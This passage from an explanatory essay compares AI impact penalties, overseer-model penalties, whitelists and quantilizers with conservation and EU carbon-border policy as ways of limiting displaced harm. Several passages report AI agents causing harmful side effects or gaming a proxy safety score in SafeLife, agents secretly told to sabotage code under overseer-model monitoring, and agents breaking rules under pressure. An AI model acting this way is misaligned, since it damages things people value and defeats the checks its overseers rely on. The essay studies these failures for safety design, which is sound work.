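| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

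A penalty weight of 0.5 reduced the disturbance of green patterns by about a fifth but increased the disturbance of yellow ones tenfold. Yellow cells that had appeared since the start counted as deviations, so the agent destroyed them to bring the grid closer to its starting state. The average episode grew from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000.

The penalty gave the agent a new reason to destroy things, as the starting-state baseline did in the sushi restaurant. The result looks like severe leakage, but the agent did not move its damage from green cells to yellow ones. Dividing one change by the other would not give a leakage rate either, because the colours have different maximums. The result also comes from one trained agent per weight, and in the building task the same weight left yellow disturbance unchanged. Still, anyone who looked only at the official safety score would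 have concluded that the penalty made the agent safer.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, where a level can have billions of states. They used a single auxiliary goal that a neural network generated from random exploration and that contained no information about what mattered. In building levels with spawners, the agent caused 39% of the side effects that an ordinary agent did and earned 11% more reward. In the easiest building levels, it caused 28% of the side effects. Results were weaker elsewhere. The agent caused 63% of the side effects in crowded levels, where it also earned less reward, and about 75% when removing red cells.

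This is the best evidence that a penalty can protect something its designers never described. But the score again counted only green patterns, so it would have missed harm that moved to anything else. The researchers also did not test the removal task with spawners, where the simple penalty had done so much damage. The penalty's weight had to be set carefully, because at high settings the agent stopped moving altogether.

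### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can list every state a language-model agent might reach, or calculate how well it could pursue every other goal from each one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses other models as judges instead. The main agent scores several possible actions for usefulness. Weaker overseer models score the same actions and a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline, as attainable utility preservation does with auxiliary goals.

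The method also sets the weight automatically. The designer chooses a tolerated rate of harm, and the weight rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. With a tolerated rate of 10% and a step size of 0.1, each violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one action in ten is a violation.

Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each responsible for one concern, such as honesty or fairness. The table shows the results for one game.

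| Tolerated rate | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

Mild penalties did not reduce the reward, but stricter ones removed much of it. The loss was larger in 300 coding tasks, in which the researchers secretly told the main agent to sabotage some of its work. With a tolerated rate of 10%, the share of tasks that ended with sabotaged code fell from 55% to 9.7%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 29% to 15.3%. Always choosing the agent's most minimal attempt, which was never sabotaged, would have solved 12%.

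The arithmetic of an impact penalty therefore scales to current models, but the penalty loses some generality. The five overseers check for five kinds of harm, and the weight responds only to the 13 kinds that people labelled. If the agent turned to another kind, the method would record its actions as harmless and ease the penalty. The baseline in the games was the available action with the fewest violations, so the method needed a model that could already recognise violations. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run rate is a poor way to prevent rare catastrophes.

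Other penalties for language-model agents are more explicitly lists of rules. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a penalty for breaking rules that a program can check, such as reading something before changing it or not repeating a refused request. Violations fell almost to zero, and the agents still completed most of their tasks. The penalty worked for those rules, but it gives an agent no reason to avoid damage that no rule describes.

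Some software around the agent still addresses reversibility. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. It also describes labels in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's provider can use these labels to mark it as read-only or destructive, but they are only advisory. If a provider forgot to mark a compression tool as destructive when it deletes the original files, a storage agent that trusted the labels would treat the tool as harmless.

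### How a penalty can leak

Like a ban, which moves harm to whatever it doesn't name, a penalty moves harm to whatever it penalizes too lightly for the damage done. To measure this leakage, testers would have to compare the fall in harm that the penalty covers with the rise in harm that it leaves out or penalizes too lightly.

Suppose the storage agent can free 100 GB by permanently deleting either fifty worthless old log files or one valuable research database. If relative reachability weights every state equally, deleting the database incurs 50% of the maximum penalty and deleting the logs incurs almost 100%. An agent that would otherwise have deleted the logs now deletes the database. Activity leakage is 100%, and the rule has prevented no harm.

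Lindner and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary chemical plant, where the penalty depends on the weight of the waste released. The AI system running the plant may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Scaling the penalty up or down doesn't help, because the toxic reaction still gets a smaller penalty than the harmless one until the penalty is high enough to close the plant.

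The penalty may miss some damage entirely. Overman and Bayati prove that their method excludes every harmful action once the penalty's weight reaches B/κ, where B is the most the agent can gain by departing from the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If B is 6 and κ is 2, a weight of 3 is enough. If κ is 0.1, the weight must be 60, which would also stop much harmless work. If the overseers score one harmful action the same as the baseline, κ is zero and no weight is high enough. An agent that gains from that action will take it, and raising the weight only makes the alternatives less attractive.

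Small harms can escape the penalty in the same way. An overseer that scores actions from 0 to 10 may give a slightly harmful action the same score as doing nothing, so an agent could replace one serious harm with many small, unpenalised ones. As with Turner's whitelist, the agent will also cause a penalised harm if it gains enough from it. Designers can increase the penalty's weight, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be narrow, and that someone lowering the weight step by step could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

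Auxiliary goals can leave out a value. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options, which may differ from other people's. If all of a storage agent's auxiliary goals concern disk space, it incurs no penalty for deleting someone's thesis, because it can clean disks just as well afterwards. With a goal such as printing the thesis, the deletion would incur a penalty, but someone has to include that goal, or a random process has to generate one close enough.

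Harm done through other agents is even harder to penalise. If the storage agent asks a second agent to delete a file, the penalty includes the loss only if the first agent's model of the world predicts that the second will comply. With a stepwise baseline, the model has to predict this when the first agent sends the request, because afterwards the deletion would happen even if that agent did nothing more.

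The nearest experiment is *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), in which language-model agents did favours for one another that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harming that team cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. However, the researchers had told the agents which third party to consider.

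A penalty that measures side effects against an inaction baseline is almost bound to miss market leakage. In the earlier example, a restricted agent frees less space, so the charge for disk space rises and other departments' agents delete more. If the restricted agent had done nothing, the charge would have risen even more, so compared with that baseline, the agent has reduced the other departments' losses. It may therefore free too little space without being penalised for the deletions that result.

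### The comparison with a carbon price

A carbon price resembles an impact penalty because it charges for harm wherever a covered company causes it, without banning particular activities. A company can't avoid the charge by switching from one covered product to another. But emissions can still move to sources the scheme doesn't cover, and wider schemes have lower forecast leakage. Similarly, an impact penalty that measures more kinds of damage should leave the agent fewer alternatives with low penalties.

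A carbon price has two advantages over an impact penalty. First, every tonne of carbon dioxide does equal damage, so a single price is fair to all sources. An impact penalty has to add up broken vases, deleted files and missed meals, which have no natural common unit. The penalty on the chemical plant is like a tax on the weight of everything that leaves a chimney, whether it is poisonous or not. Second, a carbon price applies to actual emissions, which a regulator can check, while an impact penalty depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. It can therefore punish an agent for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken, a problem with no equivalent in a carbon market.

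Amodei and colleagues described side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, or harms to others, which are what people want to avoid. A side effect that everybody likes does no harm. A carbon price charges directly for one negative externality, while an impact penalty penalizes change and relies on most unplanned changes being bad.

### Can people teach an agent which effects matter?

Defenders of impact penalties have a good answer to part of this criticism, since they never claimed that a penalty would prevent all harm. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli treat designing an objective as a repeated process, in which people notice a mistake, correct the objective and try again. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from doing anything irreversible in the meantime, including resisting correction. A penalty that leaks a little could still do this if people can notice and repair the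 harm it lets through.

They can also point to SafeLife, where one uninformative goal was enough to protect patterns it did not describe. If abilities are as closely correlated as this result suggests, a value missing from the auxiliary goals will often be safe anyway. The designer can improve the odds by choosing relevant goals. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to handle vases, then to clean, and then to use factory equipment. When it later takes on a more ambitious job, it would be penalised for damaging anything those skills involve. Amodei and colleagues similarly expected side effects to be more alike across jobs than the jobs themselves are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

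The most direct remedy for wrong penalties is to learn them from people. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight in relative reachability and learning the weights from human feedback. In the storage example, the agent would reverse its choice if people said the database mattered more than the logs. Lindner and colleagues suggested that the agent ask the designer before going ahead when the penalty is high. That would work best if the agent rarely asked, since few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command after dozens of requests for approval.

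*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* summarises work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which agents learn a separate penalty for side effects from feedback. The agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only within a fixed "slack", the amount of task performance that people are willing to lose. With a slack of 10%, a storage agent asked to free 100 GB could stop at 90 GB to spare a thesis. If sparing the thesis meant stopping at 80 GB, the agent would delete it, however strongly people had objected. The 2026 paper reverses the order, so that the agent first rules out unacceptable harm to others and then pursues its task with the remaining options.

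This all depends on whether the lessons carry over to new cases, as in Armstrong's proposal that a robot could learn from a few bans what they have in common. Krakovna and colleagues doubted that feedback alone would teach an agent to avoid side effects in general, and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. They proposed combining the two, so that the penalty covers cases nobody has commented on and feedback corrects how heavily it counts each effect. This seems the most promising version, because a general penalty and human judgements are likely to miss different harms. Both will still miss some of the same ones, such as deleted backups whose loss nobody notices until a drive fails.

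## What reduces leakage once a rule is in place?

Bans, whitelists and penalties all miss some harms, so the response to displaced harm also matters. Leakage falls when people no longer need what a rule takes away, or can get it without causing harm. Widening the rule also helps, but activity can then move past the new boundary. The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from simulations and single projects. The equivalent remedies for AI agents are untested proposals unless a test is mentioned.

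Balmford and colleagues suggest five approaches to leakage in conservation: report lost production, reduce demand, protect places where there is little production to displace, raise yields nearby, and steer any production that still moves to places where it does less damage.

### Report what the rule takes away

A conservation project can measure how much less food or timber people produce on its land, which indicates how much production might move elsewhere. Tracing where the lost production went is much harder, so Balmford and colleagues would put most of the effort into preventing leakage. Yet in a preliminary survey of 100 managers of tropical conservation projects, 37% said they had never heard of leakage, and fewer than half reported trying to limit it. Managers also have a reason to overlook leakage, because counting it usually shrinks the benefit they can claim.

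A company could similarly log each deletion that its rule blocked and what the storage agent deleted next. The log would show where to look for displaced harm. But an agent that has read the rule may never attempt a forbidden deletion, which would leave the log empty. The company would then need to compare the agent's deletions in runs with and without the rule.

### Reduce demand

A rule causes less leakage if people also need less of the product it restricts, because less has to be replaced from elsewhere. Balmford and colleagues suggest that a project restricting firewood collection could also provide stoves that burn less wood. Suppose a village burns 100 tonnes a year and can no longer collect 30 of them. If the stoves cut consumption by 30%, nobody has to collect wood elsewhere. But villagers may spend what they save on other things that harm wildlife, and some ways of cutting demand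 leave people without essential goods.

The company could lower the storage agent's target when it introduces the ban. The ban puts 60 GB of tagged files off limits, so with a new target of 40 GB the agent would delete the same 40 GB of untagged files as before. Leakage would be zero, but the company would get 60 GB less space. A flexible target, such as "free up to 100 GB but stop before deleting anyone's work", would let the agent free more where it safely can. Softer wording may not be enough by itself, since removing the explicit order to reach a target reduced breaches only slightly in the test by Li and colleagues.

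The equivalent of the stove is to make the disk fill more slowly, for example by stopping a program from saving duplicate copies. This reduces the need for deletions without leaving the company short of space.

### Protect things that are costly to lose and cheap to spare

Some land can be restored with almost no loss of production. Balmford and colleagues mention "Peter Pan" forests, which people cut repeatedly, partly to keep their claim to the land, but never farm. Another example is abandoned fish or shrimp ponds where mangroves once grew. Projects can also choose places with much richer wildlife, or much lower yields, than the places where production would move. But nature is usually most at risk on land that people can use productively, so a project that avoids all such land may protect little that was in danger.

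The company could use the same principle to decide which files to tag. Suppose it tags only 2 GB of theses, and the agent replaces every gigabyte it can't delete. The leakage rate is still 100%, but the agent deletes only 2 GB more of other files. If the theses are worth 20 times as much per gigabyte as those files, harm-weighted leakage is 5%. But the other 58 GB lose their protection, so the company has to be fairly sure which files matter.

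### Provide a harmless way to finish

The Gola Rainforest Project in Sierra Leone helps local farmers grow more cocoa and staple crops on the land they already use. According to Balmford and colleagues, this slows deforestation and limits how much clearing farmers move elsewhere. They give no figures for either effect, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works.

In a hypothetical example, farmers plan to grow 100 tonnes of cocoa on 200 hectares, but 40 of those hectares are forest that a project is meant to protect. At half a tonne per hectare, the remaining 160 hectares would produce only 80 tonnes. If better seeds and training raise the yield by 25%, the farmers get their 100 tonnes without clearing any forest.

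Clearing forest could become more profitable, because each newly cleared hectare would also produce 25% more cocoa. Balmford and colleagues therefore call for safeguards against this rebound along with the farming support. In a project in India's Spiti Valley, villagers receive training and payments for herding methods that lose fewer animals to snow leopards, and in return they set aside land for wild grazing animals.

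For an AI agent, the counterpart is a safe tool that does the job about as well as the forbidden action. A company that bans deletions could give the storage agent access to cheap archive storage. The closest test is Kanchi's experiment. Agents that could no longer interfere with each other had time to take turns, and almost no harm moved. But Kanchi did not compare this with a version in which taking turns was impossible, so we can't tell how much the safe option helped.

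### Steer what still moves

If some production has to move, conservation groups and their partners can try to decide where it goes. They might help farmers raise yields in a region that supplies the same market but has less wildlife, or even allow limited clearing there. Balmford and colleagues point out that deliberate displacement is easier to track than displacement through a market. The project should still deduct the resulting damage from the benefit it reports.

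A whitelist steers an agent in this way by limiting deletions to one folder. A less restrictive option is to set graded penalties for harming neighbours, so that the agent doesn't treat everything outside the ban alike. Suppose the storage agent gets 2 points for each gigabyte it frees, up to 100 GB. Tagged files remain forbidden, and the penalty per gigabyte for deleting other files is 0 points for old installers, 1 for routine documents and 5 for recent research. With 50 GB of installers and 30 GB of documents on the disk, the agent frees 80 GB and stops, because deleting research would lower its score. Without the penalties, it would have no reason to delete the installers first.

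This is an impact penalty with weights that people choose, so it has the same gaps as other impact penalties.

### The EU's charge on imports

The European Union has extended carbon pricing to goods from factories abroad, which its own carbon market does not cover. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism applies to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023, and the charge has applied since January 2026.

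According to ICAP, an international forum for governments with carbon markets, companies that import at least 50 tonnes of covered goods a year must declare the emissions from producing those goods and hand over certificates the following September. The first deadline, for goods imported in 2026, is 30 September 2027. The European Commission's report on *the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) estimates that the 50-tonne threshold exempts about 90% of importers but still covers 99% of the emissions.

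Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, as the legal news site Mondaq explains, and importers need fewer if someone has already paid a carbon price abroad. The certificate price follows the EU's permit auctions and was €75.28 in the second quarter of 2026, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*.

Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel whose production released 1,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Without deductions, it would owe about €128,000. But European steelmakers still receive many permits free, and importers get a matching deduction. If free permits covered 97.5% of these emissions, the company would owe about €3,200.

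The charge will grow as the EU phases out free permits, a process due to end in 2034. In July 2026, the Commission proposed extending the phase-out to 2038 for the industries concerned, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

The mechanism's charge is still small and recent, so most of the evidence on how it affects leakage comes from forecasts. On average, measures against leakage are forecast to lower the leakage rate by about 9 percentage points. Leakage also fell in OECD simulations, because European buyers switched to countries that produce with less carbon. Some of that benefit could be illusory if foreign companies send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

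An early study of Indian steel, which the European Commission cites, found that cleaner exporters raised their prices by 2–3%, while the most polluting exporters' prices fell by around 9%. Buyers had apparently begun to favour cleaner steel before the charge took effect, but the prices don't show whether total emissions fell.

### Leakage at the new edge

The charge covers steel but not most things made from it. A European refrigerator factory therefore pays more for both European and imported steel, while a foreign factory can use steel that carries no carbon charge and sell its refrigerators in Europe without paying one. The Commission warns that leakage is likely to shift from basic materials to these "downstream" goods. The Centre for European Reform's *Where extending the EU’s carbon border adjustment mechanism does – and does not – make sense* (2026) adds that companies can avoid the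 charge by turning steel into components abroad before importing it.

Scrap metal is another gap. The mechanism counts scrap as emission-free, so foreign producers can use factory offcuts without paying for the carbon released in making them, while European plants do pay for it.

The Commission responded by proposing in December 2025 to add about 180 products to the list, according to Silva (2026) in *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*. The European Parliament wanted 457, and on 1 December 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed on 417, starting in January 2028. Parliament and the member states still have to adopt the deal formally.

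A product had to meet three criteria to join the list, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026):

- carbon costs make up at least 5% of its total cost;
- imports make up at least 10% of the EU market for it;
- making it causes at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions.

The longer list raises the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, but it still has a cutoff, so a product whose carbon costs are 4.9% of the total escapes the charge entirely. Leakage from products below the cutoff should be milder, because a company has less reason to move production when carbon is a small part of its costs. For the same reason, the Centre for European Reform opposes adding products that contain little carbon-intensive material. Adding them would raise prices and create paperwork while preventing little leakage.

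The import charge doesn't help European companies that sell abroad. As free permits disappear, a European steelmaker pays for carbon on everything it makes, including steel for countries where its competitors pay nothing. If it loses those customers, production may move to more polluting plants. The Commission expects the affected industries to receive about 15 million fewer free permits over 2026 and 2027, worth around €1.4 billion at €95 each. It has proposed a temporary fund to compensate producers at risk.

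*Export Carbon Leakage* (Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz, 2026) compares four longer-term solutions and finds none clearly best. The EU could refund carbon costs on exports, give exporters extra free permits, or withdraw permits more slowly from industries that export. These three work fairly quickly but weaken the incentive to cut emissions unless companies must meet conditions in return. The fourth, paying for cleaner factories, preserves that incentive but costs more and takes longer to reduce leakage.

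A company could face the same trade-off with its storage agent. Letting the agent delete some tagged files whenever it falls short of its target would give it less reason to delete untagged ones, but would also weaken the ban.

### Ask first, then revise the rule

When a ban blocks an agent's easiest route, the agent could stop and ask before taking the next one. The storage agent might report that it has freed 55 GB harmlessly and that freeing more would mean deleting files people may want. Someone could then accept the 55 GB, approve particular deletions or buy more storage.

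Such requests should be rare because people may tire of reviewing them, as Anthropic's testers seemed to. The instructions also have to make it acceptable for an agent to stop, since agents in Unfinished-Bench broke more rules under pressure to keep going.

The company can also revise the ban after each leak it measures. The EU's three criteria suggest which neighbours to add first: those the ban gives the agent a strong reason to use, those the agent can easily reach, and those whose loss would do the most damage. This is more selective than adding everything that resembles the protected category.

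After each revision, the company should repeat the test. Suppose a ban causes 0.10 extra harmful deletions of untagged files per run, and 0.08 of them are in one folder. Protecting that folder could cut the extra harm to 0.02. But if the agent deletes files in another folder instead and the total stays near 0.10, extending the list of protected folders isn't reducing the harm, and giving the agent a safe way to finish the task would probably help more.

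The EU's revision will take about two years from proposal to enforcement. A company could change an agent's instructions and repeat a test much faster. The Commission expects importers to find new ways around the charge, and wants the power to respond without waiting for new legislation.

### Limit how hard the agent optimizes

Another approach is to stop the agent from searching for the best option. Cross and colleagues use a railway example to show why this might help. In it, an agent wrongly gives its highest score to the switch setting that makes two trains collide. With no optimizing power, the agent chooses among four settings at random, so the chance of a crash is 25%. Under one of their formulas, the agent becomes more likely to choose higher-scoring settings as its optimizing power grows. With the scores in the example, the chance of a crash is 31% at a power of 1 and 70% at a power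 of 10.

They present their results as a reason to consider designs such as the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts with ordinary actions, such as the ways employees have cleared disks in the past. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, then chooses at random from a top fraction, q.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common plans for clearing a disk. The least effective frees 0.1 GB, the next 0.2 GB, and so on up to 100 GB. The most effective plan frees 100 GB by deleting the only copy of a research database, and the others do no harm.

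| How the agent chooses | Average space freed | Chance of deleting the database |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 100 GB | 100% |
| Random from top 1% | 99.6 GB | 10% |
| Random from top 10% | 95.1 GB | 1% |
| Random from top 50% | 75.1 GB | 0.2% |
| Random from all plans | 50.1 GB | 0.1% |

Choosing from the top 10% gives up about 5 GB on average and cuts the chance of disaster from certainty to 1%. In general, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. With q at 10%, the average harm is therefore at most ten times what ordinary behaviour would cause, even if the designers never thought of that harm.

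Performance can fall much further. If good plans are rare, even the top 10% will include many poor ones. A quantilizer also works badly with a fixed target. If the agent must free exactly 100 GB and chooses from the top 10% of plans, it succeeds in only one run in 100, when it deletes the database. With a target of 90 GB, every plan in the top 10% is good enough.

A quantilizer can still leak under a ban. In another invented case, it picks at random from the top 10% of 1,000 plans. Of those 100 plans, 50 delete tagged files and 5 delete valuable untagged ones. After a ban removes the 50, the agent picks from the top 95 of the remaining 950 plans, including 45 that previously ranked too low. If 9 of those 45 delete valuable untagged files, the chance of that harm rises from 5% to about 15%, while the chance of deleting tagged files falls from 50% to zero. The leakage rate is about 19%. An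 agent that always takes the best plan might switch from always deleting tagged files to always deleting untagged ones, a leakage rate of 100%.

This protection depends on ordinary behaviour being fairly safe. If employees routinely delete one another's untagged files, a quantilizer that imitates those employees will too. Small risks also add up over many jobs. An agent with a 1% chance of deleting an irreplaceable database on each job has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent jobs.
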